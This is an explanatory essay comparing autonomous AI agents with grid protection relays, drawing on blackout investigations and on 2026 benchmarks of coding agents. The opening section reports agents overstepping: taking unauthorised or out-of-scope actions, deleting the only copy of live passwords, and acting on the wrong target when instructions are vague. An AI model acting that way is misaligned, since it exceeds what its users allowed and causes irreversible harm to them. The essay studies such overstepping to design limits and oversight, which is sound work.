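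Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may have prevented some of the violations, or the more careful agents may have asked more often. But in 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked the user something, the agent asked its first question only after its first unauthorised action, too late to prevent it.

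These figures don't measure how often agents go too far in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues based every task on a case where an agent had gone too far, and added pressure to do so again. The simulated user also always replied, and each run was limited to five minutes. But the test counts only the unauthorised actions on its list, so it may miss others.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied harmless programming requests. In one, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and the agent deletes the only copy of the passwords for a live system along with the rubbish. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, agents took an out-of-scope action in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. The software around the model made more difference than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands,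 which tends to ask before continuing.

Telling an agent what it is allowed to do helps, though it is hard to say how much. In 76 paired scenarios, Qu and colleagues removed only the passage that stated this, and the rate for one model in Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. When they also varied other features of the scenarios, the difference for that model shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

Qu and colleagues also chose their scenarios to tempt agents, keeping only those in which a scripted reckless agent fell into traps that a scripted cautious one avoided. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the scoring rules had flagged turned out to be harmless. *SNARE* (2026) generated scenarios to provoke overeager behaviour and found it in 19.5% of its runs, so the similarity to AuthorizationBench's figure is probably a coincidence.

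Vague instructions make overstepping more likely. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 2,208 versions of 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or silencing an alert. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action and the target, and in how far a mistake would spread. The agents worked without an approval gate. Depending on the configuration, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 27.0–46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8–67.8% of the runs where they took any action.

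The clarity of the target mattered most. Among runs in which an agent acted, 9.6% affected a wrong object when the instruction named the exact one, compared with 75.1% when it used a phrase such as "the old one", which could fit several objects. The possible damage hardly affected whether agents acted. They went ahead in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread to shared or live systems.

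Agents also did worst on shared controls, where the delay should be longest. These include the settings that direct traffic or raise alerts for many systems at once. Agents exceeded their scope in 59.8% and 77.2% of runs in the two task categories involving shared controls, compared with 14.4–37.6% in the other seven. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person in the loop for such controls. They also warn that their test does not predict how often incidents happen, since real companies have approval steps and staff who can clear up an ambiguity.

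A relay can't open a neighbour's breaker by mistake if no wire connects the two. A company can limit its agents similarly by giving the payment-server agent credentials for that server alone and a separate channel for warning everyone else. It also has to keep other credentials out of reach, such as the token that PocketOS's agent found in an unrelated file.

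## What did the blackouts of 1965 and 2003 show about acting too soon and too late?

Limiting what a relay or an agent can act on does not stop it from making mistakes within those limits. On 9 November 1965, a relay in Ontario disconnected a healthy line it was meant to protect, and about 30 million people lost power. There were two more large blackouts in 2003, one in North America and one in Italy. In all three, machines disconnected equipment that should have stayed in service, and people who could have limited the damage did not act in time.

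### A threshold that went stale

The Sir Adam Beck No. 2 power station, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River, sent power north towards Toronto over five lines. In 1956, a breaker failed to open during a fault on one of them, and Beck lost all its generation. This led the utility, Ontario Hydro, to reconsider its backup protection, and in January 1963 it changed the backup relays so that they would also respond if a breaker stuck at the next station down the line.

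The Federal Power Commission (1965), which investigated the blackout for the US president, found that the new setting made a backup relay trip at about 375 megawatts. The line could carry much more, but the relay had to be sensitive enough to detect distant faults. In 1963, the setting was harmless because the lines carried far less than 375 megawatts.

By the autumn of 1965, breakdowns at another Ontario power station had forced the province to import more power from the United States, and demand was rising towards its winter peak. The average flow on one of the lines reached 356 megawatts, 5% below the relay's threshold. Power flows always fluctuate a little, and at 5:16:11 p.m. a fluctuation reached the threshold. The relay tripped the line, and its power moved onto the other four, pushing each above its own relay's threshold. All five lines tripped in less than 2.7 seconds. About 1,500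 megawatts that had been going north then surged south and east into New York State, where the network broke apart.

The relay had worked as its engineers had set it. Investigators did not trace the blackout to it until 15 November, partly because they had no damaged equipment to find. Ontario Hydro told them that its operators did not know about the 375-megawatt setting. If the operators had known, they could have seen the margin shrinking and asked for a new setting or moved some of the load.

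The common practice of setting an overcurrent relay at least 30% above the largest load would have required a threshold of more than 460 megawatts. A relay set that high would have missed some of the distant faults that Ontario Hydro wanted it to catch. Pond and colleagues describe utilities going back and forth between settings. This case fits their account well, since a missed trip in 1956 led to the sensitive setting that caused a false trip nine years later.

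New York City kept its power for another 12 minutes. Its utility, Consolidated Edison, had been importing power from upstate, but within seconds it was sending more than 500 megawatts the other way. It had about 1,100 megawatts of spare capacity running, but steam plants cannot raise their output that fast. One large generator with 350 megawatts to spare had added only 110 when the system failed.

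The operator had full authority to cut off parts of the city or disconnect from the neighbouring utilities. According to the Federal Power Commission, the operator did not make "an immediate clear-cut decision", and the city went dark at 5:28 p.m. The industry's guidelines told operators to stay connected to their neighbours if at all possible, but let them cut a connection if an overload endangered equipment. Nobody had specified how far the grid's frequency should fall before an operator disconnected. The Commission thought that a clear frequency display and a fixed minimum frequency might have saved the system. It also warned that a utility that disconnects too early makes things worse for its neighbours.

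A power station on the St. Lawrence River did better because its designers had planned for the loss of its lines to Canada. When its connections failed, automatic equipment shut down five of its 16 generators, and the other 11 kept supplying nearby factories. Beck had no such equipment because nobody had expected all five of its northern lines to fail at once.

### An hour without alarms

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. It had no alarm for its own failure. The control room's computers kept collecting correct measurements, but the operators relied on alarms to notice changes. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, computer staff restarted a failed server at 3:08 p.m. and believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen and they did not check with the control room.

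FirstEnergy then lost three major lines:

| Time | Line | Load, as a share of its emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| 3:05 p.m. | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 3:32 p.m. | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 3:41 p.m. | Star–South Canton | 93% |

All three lines had touched trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. The relays tripped correctly, because these were real short circuits. But each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and the smaller lines around Akron began to sag and fail too.

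At 2:32 p.m., the neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), telephoned FirstEnergy to ask about a brief trip on the Star–South Canton line, which the two companies shared. FirstEnergy had seen no sign of it. When AEP called again at 3:19 p.m. with confirmation from its own relay, a FirstEnergy operator replied that there had been no alarms and so there was no problem. A minute later, AEP decided that its evidence was a "fluke", although it was correct.

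Staff at the Perry nuclear plant called FirstEnergy three times about voltage swings, and warned at 3:46 p.m. that the plant was close to shutting down. By then, a FirstEnergy operator had told the computer staff that nothing was updating. Yet at 3:56 p.m., after another caller warned of a severe overload, FirstEnergy's control room operators still thought American Electric Power must have lost some equipment.

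MISO, the regional organisation that oversaw FirstEnergy's grid, could not see the danger clearly either. An analyst there had switched off a computer model's automatic updates to correct an error, then forgotten to switch them back on and gone to lunch. When somebody noticed, the model failed again because it lacked the status of a power line elsewhere in Ohio.

Shedding load would have helped, and FirstEnergy could have shed less if it had acted sooner. The investigators simulated cutting off 500 to 1,000 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 3:41 p.m. This might not have saved the Star–South Canton line, which was already touching a tree, but it would have kept the next major line, Sammis–Star, in service. Just before Sammis–Star tripped at 4:05:57 p.m., FirstEnergy would have had to cut off 1,500 megawatts, more than a fifth of the area's demand that day. The Task Force concluded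 that even this late cut could have averted the wider blackout, which left tens of millions of people without power.

FirstEnergy would have struggled to make such a cut quickly, even with working alarms. It had no automatic load shedding for low voltage and could switch off few customers remotely. Its emergency plan was meant for a shortage of generation and relied on sending staff out to operate switches. The operators had the authority to shed load, but they did not know they needed to.

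### When a heavy load looks like a fault

The Sammis–Star line was carrying about 120% of its rated current, and the voltage at its Star end had fallen to about 91% of normal. No tree had touched the line, but a zone 3 relay, set to provide backup protection far beyond the line, registered the high current and low voltage as a distant fault.

Current rises under heavy load, and voltage drops when the grid is under stress. Both changes reduce the impedance that a distance relay measures. If a load's impedance falls inside a zone meant for faults, engineers call this load encroachment.

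The relay has some protection against this mistake because it also measures how far the current lags behind the voltage. Engineers express this lag as an angle. It might be 80° in a short circuit and 10° under an ordinary load. Many relays have a circular zone, which reaches farthest at the angle typical of a fault and less far at other angles:

reach = Z₃ × cos(θ − φ)

Here Z₃ is the zone 3 setting in ohms, θ is the angle of a fault on the line, and φ is the angle the relay measures.

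Suppose a line is 200 kilometres long and has an impedance of 0.3 ohms per kilometre, like the line in the earlier example. Its zone 3 setting covers twice its length, which is 120 ohms at 80°. On a normal day, the relay measures 130,000 volts and 1,000 amperes at 10°, which gives an impedance of 130 ohms. The zone reaches only 120 × cos 70°, or 41 ohms, at that angle, so the load is safely outside it.

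Then some neighbouring lines fail. The current doubles to 2,000 amperes and the voltage falls by 10% to 117,000 volts. The impedance drops to 58.5 ohms, which is still outside the zone if the angle stays at 10°. But a strained grid carries more reactive power, which flows back and forth to maintain magnetic fields without doing useful work, and this makes the current lag further behind the voltage. If the angle grows to 30°, the zone reaches 120 × cos 50°, or 77 ohms. The load's impedance is now inside the zone, so the relay trips a line that has no fault.

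Reactive power on the Sammis–Star line was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day. *Avoiding Cascading Protection Tripping in Transmission Systems* (Krebs et al., 2009) plots the relay's measurements, which confirm that the extra reactive power moved the impedance into the tripping area.

Zone 3's delay of a second or two did not prevent the mistake. The delay gives a nearer relay time to clear a real fault, but an overload is still there after two seconds, so waiting did not help the relay distinguish the overload from a fault.

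Between 4:06 and 4:11 p.m., another thirteen important lines tripped in the same way, some on zone 2 relays set to reach as far as zone 3 relays. The Task Force says these relays greatly widened and sped up the blackout but did not cause it. Without those trips, the overloaded lines might have lasted another 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something. One smaller line had carried 160–180% of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it touched a tree.

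The Task Force thinks operators might have used that extra time to shed load, but FirstEnergy's operators had already let an hour pass. By 4:06 p.m., though, they knew that their alarms had failed.

### Twenty minutes and a telephone call

At 3:01 a.m. on 28 September 2003, the Lukmanier line, which carried power through Switzerland towards Italy, touched a tree and tripped. Attempts to reconnect it failed because a device called a synchro-check, which compares the voltages on the two sides of an open breaker, keeps the breaker from closing if they are too far out of phase. They were too far out of phase because so much power was flowing over the other lines. Krebs and colleagues blame wrong settings on the device, but such checks can prevent damage. During the August blackout, a Michigan line without one reclosed while its two sides were 70° out of phase, which could have damaged generators,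 although investigators found no sign that it did.

The power moved onto another Swiss line, the San Bernardino, which could carry the overload for about 15 minutes. According to a news report republished by Electricity Forum, the Swiss coordination centre, ETRANS, telephoned the Italian grid operator, GRTN, at 3:11 a.m., when ten of those minutes had already passed. It asked GRTN to reduce imports by 300 megawatts.

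The overload continued for too long. UCTE's *After the Italian nation-wide black-out on 28 September 2003*, a statement from the association of continental grid operators, reports that the second Swiss line tripped about 20 minutes after the first. Almost immediately, all the lines between Italy and the rest of Europe tripped too. About 55 million people lost power, some for up to 18 hours.

Switzerland and Italy disagreed about who had been slow. Modern Power Systems (2004) reports that UCTE's final investigation named two main causes: the failure to reclose the first line and the slow reaction of the Swiss operators. The chairman of ETRANS replied that ETRANS had acted "correctly and quickly enough". The Swiss energy office, SFOE, said that ETRANS had made its request immediately and that the Italian response was too slow. The recorded times do not support the claim that the request was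 immediate, and GRTN had only about five minutes left when ETRANS called.

Part of the problem was that no single control room could both see the overload and correct it. Stefanini and Masera (2006), in *Electric System vulnerabilities*, point out that the Italian operator, GRTN, had no direct view of events in other countries. The Swiss could see the overload but could not cut demand in Italy, and GRTN, which could, had to learn about the problem by telephone.

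Krebs and colleagues say the operators should have disconnected the electric pumps that some hydroelectric stations use at night to move water uphill. That would have relieved the lines without cutting power to any household.

Machines then made things worse by acting too soon. After Italy separated from its neighbours, it had too little generation and its frequency fell. The rules required power stations to stay connected down to 47.5 hertz, but 21 of 52 stations stopped supplying power, most because they had disconnected at about 49 hertz. Stefanini and Masera suspect that the owners had chosen cautious settings to protect their own equipment.

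### Different errors, different remedies

The people who acted too late needed better information or a clearer rule, and more authority would not have helped them. Consolidated Edison's operator knew there was an emergency but had no clear rule for when to cut the city off, and needed a fixed frequency limit. FirstEnergy's operators needed a working alarm, because they did not know there was an emergency until most of the time for useful action had passed. GRTN learned of the overload late and from someone else, and needed its own view of the Swiss lines.

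The relays at Beck and Sammis could trip lines without human approval, and their measurements were accurate, but they responded to heavy load as if it were a fault. A longer delay would not have corrected this, so engineers had to raise the threshold or add another way to distinguish heavy load from a fault.

After the 2003 blackout, NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, told utilities to set zone 3 relays to tolerate temporary overloads. According to Krebs and colleagues, a relay must tolerate 150% of the line's rated current, even if the voltage has fallen to 85% of normal and the current lags the voltage by as much as 30°. NERC later made this limit mandatory in its standard PRC-023.

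The rule makes the relay less sensitive to distant faults. Suppose the 200-kilometre line is rated at 1,400 amperes. At 150% of that current and 85% of the voltage, the relay measures 110,500 / 2,100, or 52.6 ohms. The zone must not reach that far at 30°, so the zone 3 setting can be at most 52.6 / cos 50°, or about 82 ohms. The 58.5-ohm overload that caused the false trip is now outside the zone. But the zone reaches only 273 kilometres instead of 400, so the relay no longer backs up protection for faults in the last 127 kilometres, and it will miss more if other lines also feed the fault.

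According to Krebs and colleagues, utilities had to adjust several thousand relays and switch off the third zone altogether in some older ones. Newer digital relays can avoid much of this loss of coverage, because an engineer can block tripping only at angles typical of a load and keep the long reach for everything else. Such a relay may still miss a fault through a poor conductor, such as a tree, because the added resistance brings the fault's angle closer to a load's. Utilities can also use relays that compare the current at both ends of a line, which do not trip because of a heavy load.

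The human failures needed other changes. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a NERC report, lists poor tree-cutting, weak operator training and a lack of tools for seeing the state of the grid. Studies of earlier large blackouts had found all of these problems. NERC could not enforce its standards in 2003, and Congress passed a law in 2005 to make them mandatory.

### What an agent's owner can take from this

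The threshold at Beck became outdated in less than three years although nobody had changed it, and the same could happen with the retailer's agent. Suppose the company lets the agent block any unfamiliar address that receives more than 10 gigabytes an hour, when the largest normal backup sends 4. If the business grows until a backup sends 9.5, the next contractor who moves one to a new address will probably trigger a false trip. Because a yearly review might come too late, the company should continuously measure the gap between normal activity and each threshold, warn the people who run the servers when it narrows, and make sure they know what the thresholds are.

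An approval gate can fail the way FirstEnergy's control room did. If the on-call engineer's monitoring page froze an hour ago, the engineer may refuse a justified request to isolate the payment server because everything on the page looks normal. The request should include current measurements from a separate source and show when each was last updated, and the monitoring system should raise an alarm when its own data stops arriving. The agent shouldn't override a refusal because it thinks the engineer is misinformed, but it should be able to take the same evidence to a second person. FirstEnergy's neighbour didn't do this after deciding that its own relay's record was a fluke.

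## How can many local trips add up to a blackout?

Owners usually set each relay to protect one piece of equipment, and nothing in that arrangement limits how many relays can trip at once. On 28 April 2025, wind farms and solar plants across Spain disconnected one after another as the voltage rose, and each disconnection raised the voltage further for those still connected. About 90 seconds after the first losses, mainland Spain and Portugal had no electricity.

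Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900, which was all the demand in both countries, according to Digital Substation, a trade website. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that 55 million people lost power. Portugal restored its whole grid after about 12 hours and Spain after about 16, though many places had power much sooner. A panel of 49 experts investigated for almost a year. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

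### A remedy that raised the voltage

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the back-and-forth flow that helped to trip the Sammis–Star line in 2003. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A transmission line does both:

net absorption = X × I² − B × V²

Here I is the current, V is the voltage, and X and B are constants that depend on how the line is built. The voltage normally varies little, so most of the variation comes from the current. A line lowers the voltage when it is heavily loaded and raises it when it is lightly loaded.

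At 12:03 p.m., voltage, frequency and power flows in Spain and Portugal began to swing about 0.6 times a second. Investigators traced these swings to the controls of a renewable plant. At 12:19 p.m., a slower swing began, in which generators in Spain and Portugal sped up and slowed down against those in eastern Europe about once every five seconds.

The operators reconnected ten lines, cut exports to France and switched off some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. The swings died away both times. But the voltage rose, because the current was now spread over more lines, less of it flowed north, and fewer coils were absorbing reactive power. ENTSO-E notes that the operators followed a protocol agreed between France and Spain and that the voltage stayed within its permitted range, but the rise left less margin below the upper limit.

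### How each loss caused the next

At 12:32 p.m. the voltage on Spain's 400-kilovolt network was below 420 kilovolts and the swings had stopped. In the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, work out the effect for a plant with a typical setting, a power factor of 0.98:

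Q = tan(arccos 0.98) × P ≈ 0.203 × P

P is the plant's output and Q the reactive power it absorbs, measured in megavars. Reducing P by 500 megawatts therefore removed about 100 megavars of absorption while the voltage was already rising. Then the disconnections began:

| Time | What dropped out | Power lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar units | 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada that connected several plants | 355 MW |
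| 12:33:16 | Plants at two substations near Badajoz | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces | 928 MW |

The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing 100 megavars of absorption raises the voltage at neighbouring plants by 2 kilovolts. The Granada trip then raises it by 3.3 kilovolts. A neighbour whose relay threshold is 3 kilovolts above the starting voltage trips, while another with 5 kilovolts of margin stays connected. But if the first neighbour was also absorbing 100 megavars, losing it adds another 2 kilovolts. The total rise is then 5.3 kilovolts, and the second neighbour trips too. Albustami and Taha divide the voltage rise by the remaining margin, and the cascade spreads wherever this ratio reaches 1.

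After 12:33:18 the voltage climbed steeply, and the losses came too fast to tell apart. A second later, Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe. At 12:33:21 relays disconnected the alternating-current lines to France, which kept the disturbance from spreading north.

Automatic load shedding had also started as intended, but its designers had built it for a shortage of generation. Cutting off customers reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage further. Bialek reports that blocking the load shedding would not have saved the grid either.

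### Which trips came too early?

Spain let its 400-kilovolt network run at up to 435 kilovolts, above the harmonised European limit of 420. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they had entered service. Some plants could therefore disconnect at the highest voltage the operator could allow, with no margin between the two limits. By comparison, engineers who set overcurrent relays keep a margin of about 30% between the largest load and the threshold.

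Plants were entitled to disconnect once the voltage had passed those limits in the last few seconds. The earlier trips are harder to justify. The Granada transformer tripped when the 400-kilovolt network was at 417.9 kilovolts, and Bialek says the network stayed below 435 kilovolts until 12:33:18. One reading near Badajoz was 435.4 kilovolts, but Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025) reports the panel's warning that the loss of generation may already have affected that reading.

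A relay may have tripped correctly even when the voltage on the main network was low, because many relays measured the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer. If a transformer divides the voltage by 1.7, for example, 417.9 kilovolts on one side becomes 245.8 on the other, just above the 245-kilovolt limit for Spain's lower-voltage network. The transformer can adjust its ratio, but there is typically a delay of 30 to 120 seconds before each step, and the whole cascade took about 90 seconds.

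According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026), the panel found at least ten disconnections that did not meet the requirements. Some plants' relays had thresholds below the required level, and some tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief peak pass. The panel could not determine why most of the plants in the 928-megawatt group disconnected. It had asked the owners of plants with unexplained trips for their fault recordings, but they all said they had none, according to the panel's finding quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026).

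Spain had shunt reactors available, coils that could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to decide on each connection and carry it out by hand. At 12:32 p.m., only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Automatic equipment could disconnect a power station without an operator, but connecting a reactor, one of the mildest and most reversible switching actions on a grid, required one. France lets about half of its shunt reactors connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

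ENTSO-E concludes that many interacting factors caused the blackout. One was that several conventional power stations had absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and they faced no penalty for it. The panel's simulations suggest that voltage control in particular failed, because larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Portugal's experience supports this, since its renewable plants above 1 megawatt help control the voltage and none of its generators tripped before 12:33:18.

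Who was at fault is still disputed. The Spanish grid operator's response was "Red Eléctrica did not fail" (Enlit, *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, 2026). In April 2026 Spain's competition regulator opened investigations into the operator and the large power companies. Bialek thinks the deeper cause was that Spain added wind and solar power faster than it changed how it ran the grid.

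### Three strikes

Elsewhere, a counter has caused many devices to disconnect together. On 28 September 2016, tornadoes damaged three transmission lines in South Australia. South Australian Hansard (2017), the record of the state's parliament, describes six voltage dips in two minutes. The wind farms stayed connected through the first dips. But their control software counted each dip and had a preset limit on how many a turbine would stay connected through, because every dip strains the machinery.

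InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017) quotes AEMO, the Australian market operator, as finding that nine wind farms then cut their output by 456 megawatts. Replacement power surged in over the Heywood interconnector, the main link to neighbouring Victoria. The link tripped to prevent damage, and all of South Australia lost power. According to SBS's *SA's blackout*, AEMO found that the state could have avoided a complete blackout if the wind farms had kept running. Within weeks, AEMO (2016) reported that several of the farms had changed their settings to ride through more disturbances, which suggests that at least some of the turbines could have tolerated more dips all along.

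Data centres in Virginia used similar logic. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230,000-volt line from lightning failed and left a permanent short circuit. NERC's *Incident Review* reports that equipment at each end tried to reconnect the line three times. Including the original, there were six short circuits in 82 seconds. Relays cleared each one correctly within 66 milliseconds, but the voltage nearby dropped to between 25% and 40% of normal every time.

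A data centre normally switches to batteries during such a dip and returns to the grid moments later. Many also count the dips and typically move to backup power after three within a minute, staying there until somebody reconnects them by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand disappeared with it. The total loss reached about 1,500 megawatts, and most of that demand stayed off the grid for hours.

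Automatic reclosing and the counter are both sensible on their own. Reclosing restores most lines after a passing fault, and three dips in a minute are a fair sign of a problem with a data centre's supply. Together, they let one broken part cause enough dips to reach the counter's limit of three. The dips came in pairs, at about 0, 0.5, 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds, so a counter that looked for three dips within ten seconds would not have reached its limit. But it would also have been slower to react to a supply that really was failing.

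In 2024, voltage rose to 7% above normal because the lines were suddenly carrying less power, and operators brought it back down. Two years later the problem had grown. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, reports that on 22 July 2026 a single short circuit, correctly cleared, led data centres to disconnect 2,970 megawatts of demand. The voltage then rose, and a second group of data centres that could not tolerate the high voltage disconnected another 1,099 megawatts. As with the Spanish solar plants, the first group's disconnection caused the second's. Power Magazine (2026) points out that a data centre's own log records no problem in such cases. Its computers keep running, so by its owner's measure the protection has worked.

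### Failures that wait for a bad day

The low thresholds in Spain, the counters in South Australia and the 375-megawatt setting at the Beck power station in 1965 were all in place before they did any harm. Engineers use the term "hidden failure" for a defect that has no effect in normal conditions but makes a relay trip wrongly when something else disturbs the grid. A wrong setting can do the same.

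Relays were involved in 75% of the major disturbances in the United States between 1984 and 1988, according to a much-cited study of NERC's records. "Involved" means that a relay played some part in how the disturbance unfolded, whether or not it started the disturbance.

Hidden failures matter most in large disturbances because they test many relays at once. Suppose each relay has a 1% chance of a hidden defect. A small fault that tests two relays has about a 2% chance of exposing a defect, while a disturbance that tests 100 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of exposing at least one. If the relays share a manufacturer's default setting, the defects aren't independent, and the disturbance may expose none or all 100.

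Years of trouble-free service are weak evidence that such a device works properly, because ordinary conditions rarely test it. The panel on the Iberian blackout recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection, even a harmless one, and check whether it followed the rules. An owner of AI agents could do the same with each needless lockout or isolation, even one that somebody reversed within minutes.

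### Who pays for staying connected?

A data centre's owner has good reason to leave the grid early. Suppose a needless switch to backup power costs the owner $10,000 in fuel and staff time (F), while failing to switch before a power cut costs $990,000 in damage and lost work (M). The threshold F/(F + M) is 0.01, so the owner should switch whenever the chance of a power cut is above 1%. If each needless switch also cost everyone else on the grid a total of $990,000, counting that cost would raise F to $1 million and the threshold to about 0.50.

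The owner doesn't bear that second harm, and how much each disconnection adds to it depends on how many others happen at the same time. One data centre can disconnect without anybody noticing, but sixty disconnecting together can destabilise the grid. No owner can work out the right threshold without knowing what the others will do.

Grid authorities deal with this through ride-through rules, which require equipment to stay connected during a disturbance of a given depth and length. The rules shift some of the burden back to the owner, who may have to buy sturdier equipment, accept more wear or run a slightly higher risk of damage. Because of that risk, the rules must also set an upper limit beyond which a device may disconnect to protect itself. This was a problem in Spain, where the limit was the same as the top of the normal operating range.

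Rules are often written after the equipment they cover is already in use. Wind and solar plants in PJM's area used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. In July 2026, six days before the large data-centre event, the US energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for such loads. The first set is due by 31 December 2026, but PJM does not expect the ride-through requirements until 2027.

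### Thousands of copies with one threshold

A company that runs many copies of one AI model is like a grid whose relays all came from the same factory. The copies have the same training and often the same instructions, so a false signal that misleads one of them will probably mislead the rest. Even different models share mistakes, as the three that predicted the success of software repairs did. A checker built on the same model as the agent may also share the agent's mistakes.

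Automatic systems with no AI model have already acted together in this way. The British trains that shut down together in 2019 shared protective software, and the data centres in Virginia used much the same counter.

Suppose a company assigns a copy of an agent to each of its 5,000 employees' accounts. Each copy can lock that account if a thief seems to be using it. A locked-out employee loses $100 of work an hour, and the help desk normally restores access within an hour, so F is $100. Missing a theft costs $900 more than a justified lockout. The threshold is 100 / (100 + 900), or 0.10.

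On an average day, each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of locking its account by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the company sees about five needless lockouts a day and rarely more than a dozen. But it would also average five a day if all 5,000 copies made the mistake together once every 1,000 days. A test that measures only how often one copy makes a mistake would give the same result in both situations.

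The spread of the daily total does differ. If N is the number of copies, f each copy's daily chance of a mistake, and ρ the correlation between the mistakes of any two copies, the standard deviation is:

σ = √(N × f × (1 − f) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

If the copies make mistakes independently, the correlation ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is 2.2 lockouts. Raising ρ to 0.01 increases the standard deviation to 16. If every copy makes a mistake whenever one does, ρ is 1 and the standard deviation is 158.

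Suppose the company's internet provider reroutes its traffic overnight, and at 9 a.m. every login appears to come from abroad. Each copy estimates a 12% chance of theft, which is above its threshold, and locks its account. The help desk can restore 250 accounts an hour, so restoring them all takes 20 working hours. The average employee waits ten of those hours and loses $1,000 of work, so the company loses $5 million in total.

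Each copy applied the formula correctly but used the wrong value for F. If a needless lockout costs $1,000 because thousands of others are in the queue, the threshold should be 1,000 / 1,900, or 0.53, so no copy should have acted on a 12% chance. Lockouts can also cause more lockouts, just as trips caused more trips in Spain. Employees who cannot log in will try again from their phones and home computers, which looks even more like theft. An administrator could reset all the accounts together, unless a copy has locked the administrator out too.

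### Delays, quotas and a shared limit

The company could make each copy wait for a random time before acting. If the delays are spread evenly over 30 minutes, about 167 accounts lock each minute instead of 5,000 at once. If someone watching the total pauses the agents after three minutes, the company has 500 lockouts to reverse, which takes the help desk two hours. But a real thief gets 15 more minutes on average, which adds $75 of harm per theft if the $900 of harm builds up evenly over three hours. A copy with stronger evidence should therefore wait less. The delays achieve little if nobody is watching, because all the accounts will still be locked within half an hour.

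The copies can also have different thresholds. Grid operators shed load this way. One block of customers loses power at a certain frequency, and the next loses power only if the frequency falls further, so the first cut may be enough. If the company spread its thresholds evenly between 10% and 30%, copies that shared an estimate of 12% would lock about 500 accounts. The copies with higher thresholds would miss some thefts that the others would catch.

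A quota limits lockouts directly. The company might allow 250 an hour, which is as many as the help desk can reverse. Once the quota is reached, a copy could take only a holding action, such as asking the employee for a second proof of identity. An attacker who knew about the quota could use it up by provoking false alarms on unimportant accounts before breaking into payroll. To guard against this, the company could reserve part of the quota for its most sensitive accounts, or let a copy exceed it when the evidence is very strong.

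The same false signal may set off an agent that locks people out, one that isolates servers and one that blocks internet addresses, but a quota on lockouts limits only the first. A shared limit on total disruption would cover all three. For instance, the company could require that at least 90% of employees can work at any time and that two of the three on-call engineers keep their access. Before any agent acts, software would check whether the action, including its effect on the other agents, would break the limit. Albustami and Taha's method makes a similar check on the grid by calculating whether a planned switching action would push other relays past their thresholds. In simulations of five test grids, it flagged every event that caused a second trip within the time relays take to act.

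The software has to know about every agent to do this. Spain's grid operators could neither see nor control most of the rooftop solar panels that dropped out in the first minute. Similarly, if a department sets up its own agents without telling anyone, the software can't count or limit their actions. The company also has to decide what the agents may do if the software fails. Blocking every action would leave the company defenceless, but allowing every action would remove the limit just when many things may be going wrong.

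If a thief has stolen everyone's passwords, locking all 5,000 accounts may be right, and a strict limit would cause thousands of missed trips, so a person should be able to lift the limit quickly. That person can't judge 4,500 separate requests at 9:05 a.m., so the software should combine requests that rest on the same evidence into one question. Here, the question is whether there is an innocent reason for every login to come from abroad.

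## How good is the check that the agent would wait for?

The person who must decide at 9:05 a.m. whether thousands of foreign logins have an innocent explanation may get it wrong, and so may the engineer who wakes at 3:10 a.m. to a question about the payment server. The formula for acting without waiting was based on the assumption that the reviewer never makes a mistake. When the reviewer can be wrong, waiting is worthwhile only if the reviewer would decide better than the agent by enough to make up for the delay.

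### What an unsure agent gains by asking

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse this choice with a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot can take an action, switch itself off, or let a human decide. The action has some value U to the human, who knows what it is, while the robot does not. Switching off is worth zero. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so the robot's gain from letting the human decide is:

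gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The first term is the average result when the human stops every harmful action, and the second is the best the robot can do alone. The gain is never negative, but it falls to zero if the robot is certain whether U is positive or negative, so an overconfident agent will see little reason to ask.

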